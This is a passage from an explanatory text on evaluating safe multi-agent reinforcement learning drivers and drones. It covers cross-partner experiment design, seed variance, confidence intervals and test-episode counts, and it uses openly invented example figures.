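The drone and driving studies replaced whole partners, whereas *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* kept the same partners and slightly disturbed the observations of some of them after training. These agents came from safe multi-agent methods, so their training did include cost limits. Across several benchmarks, the team's safety cost rose substantially while its task reward stayed about the same.

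Anyone who monitored only the reward would have noticed nothing. But the safety cost is a team total, so it combines the disturbed agents' own unsafe acts with any they provoked in others. Researchers would need separate costs for the undisturbed agents to show that one agent's mistake endangers its partners.

### A crossed experiment

A more decisive experiment would train some drivers with no other vehicles, some among scripted cars, and some among other learners, then test each driver in all three settings. The maps, obstacles, observations, rewards, cost rule and cost limit would stay the same. Drivers that train alone should have the same lidar as the others, even though it never detects a moving car during training, so that they aren't blind in the way the drones were.

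Learners that share a network gather more experience per simulator step than a single learner, so the comparison should match total driving time instead of the number of steps. The learners used as test traffic should come from separate training runs, because drivers that trained together may share habits that other drivers lack, like the drones' matching racing lines. The results should report collisions with vehicles and collisions with obstacles separately, along with the success rate and the number of trips that ran out of time.

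The figures below are invented and give the number of trips per 1,000 in which the driver hit another vehicle. The empty setting has no other vehicles, and in both cases every driver there hits an obstacle on about 20 trips per 1,000.

| Trained with | Case 1: tested with scripted cars | Case 1: tested with learners | Case 2: tested with scripted cars | Case 2: tested with learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
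| No other vehicles | 310 | 340 | 310 | 400 |
| Scripted cars | 15 | 120 | 15 | 60 |
| Learners | 40 | 30 | 16 | 58 |

The first case supports an interaction failure. Drivers that trained with scripted cars have eight times as many collisions when learners replace them. The roads can't be the reason, because they are the same in both tests. Nor are learners simply harder to drive among, since drivers that trained with learners collide less often there than among scripted cars. The failure depends on the combination of training partners and test partners. One way to measure this is to compare the two increases:

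(120 − 15) − (30 − 40) = 115

In the second case, collisions also become more frequent among learners, but by nearly the same amount for both groups:

(60 − 15) − (58 − 16) = 3

The learners may just drive faster or leave smaller gaps, which makes driving harder for everybody. A researcher who tested only the drivers trained with scripted cars would see collisions quadruple, and might wrongly conclude that these drivers depended on scripted traffic.

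The drivers that trained alone do badly in both cases, mostly because they have never encountered another moving car. Any test with traffic would reveal this, even one where the traffic doesn't react.

Even in the first case, the driver may fail because the learners move in unfamiliar ways that scripted cars never do, whether or not they respond to the driver. An extra test could record the learners' paths in earlier runs and replay them to the same driver, so that the movements are of the same kind but nothing responds. If the collision rate stays at 120, the learners' responses probably aren't the cause. If it clearly rises or falls, their responses matter, and the hazard meets the working definition.

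Researchers could run the same experiment with and without a cost limit. A driver trained with a Lagrangian penalty could meet its limit exactly among cars that yield, then exceed it among cars that don't. None of the driving or drone studies tests this.

### How many training runs

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can perform quite differently. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that ten runs of ordinary PPO on the same 50 driving scenes had collision rates from 1.9% to 4.5%, with a mean of 3.3%. Success rates in MetaDrive's multi-agent scenes also varied between seeds. The COX-Q experiments used one run per method, so they could easily have compared the best run of one method with the worst of another.

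Tomilin and colleagues measured how many runs a reliable comparison needs. They trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks, then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final score from different numbers of runs. An interval's half-width is the distance from the mean to either end.

| Training runs | Typical half-width, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
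| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three runs and a mean score of 50, the interval would be 30 to 70, so a rival method that scored 60 might be no better. The interval narrowed only slowly beyond five runs. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% on either side of the mean with 20 runs, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

A narrow interval from a few runs can also mislead. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three happened to agree. All of these tasks have a single agent. Tasks where several agents learn together may well need more runs, because small early differences can lead the agents to learn different behaviors.

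The crossed experiment reduces the effect of luck in training by testing each trained driver in two kinds of traffic. That luck affects both results, so much of it cancels in the difference between them. It doesn't cancel when comparing drivers trained in different ways.

### How many test episodes

Rare collisions need many test episodes. If a driver crashes in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

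p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a crash | Crash rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the four races in which the champion pilot faced three drones without contact. Even ten clean episodes would be compatible with a crash rate of one in four. The 128 episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use are much better but still too few to confirm a limit of one unsafe event per 1,000 episodes, which requires about 3,000 clean episodes.

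Comparing two small collision rates also requires many trips. An experimenter needs about 1,500 independent trips in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 15 and 30 per 1,000 trips.

### Why 40 cars are not 40 trials

The 40 trips in a 40-car episode aren't independent samples. If one trip goes badly, the others are more likely to go badly too. A single collision involves at least two cars, and the wreck may block the lane or cause further crashes. All 40 cars also meet the same layout and traffic jam, and in MetaDrive they usually share one policy.

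Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data like this. Let ρ measure how alike the outcomes of two cars in the same episode tend to be, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always the same. The 40 cars then carry about as much information as

40 / (1 + 39ρ)

independent trips. With ρ = 0.1, an invented but modest value, that is about 8 trips. With ρ = 0.5, it is about 2.

Repeated runs of the same scene may not be independent. Cornelisse and colleagues ran each of their 200 difficult scenes ten times and give the 8.7% collision rate a margin of ±0.6 points, which is the standard error for 2,000 independent runs. If all ten runs of a scene always ended the same way, there would be only 200 independent trials, and the margin would be about ±2 points. That is larger than the 1.1-point difference between replayed and IDM traffic in that test.

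The drone study's 64,000 mixed races likewise come from 1,000 line-ups, each flown from 64 sets of starting positions, and every line-up draws on the same few policies per training method. With that many races, the results are precise for those policies, but they can't show how much a new training run would differ. It is safer to treat each episode as one observation, group repeated runs of the same scene, and base any claim about a training method on the number of separate training runs.
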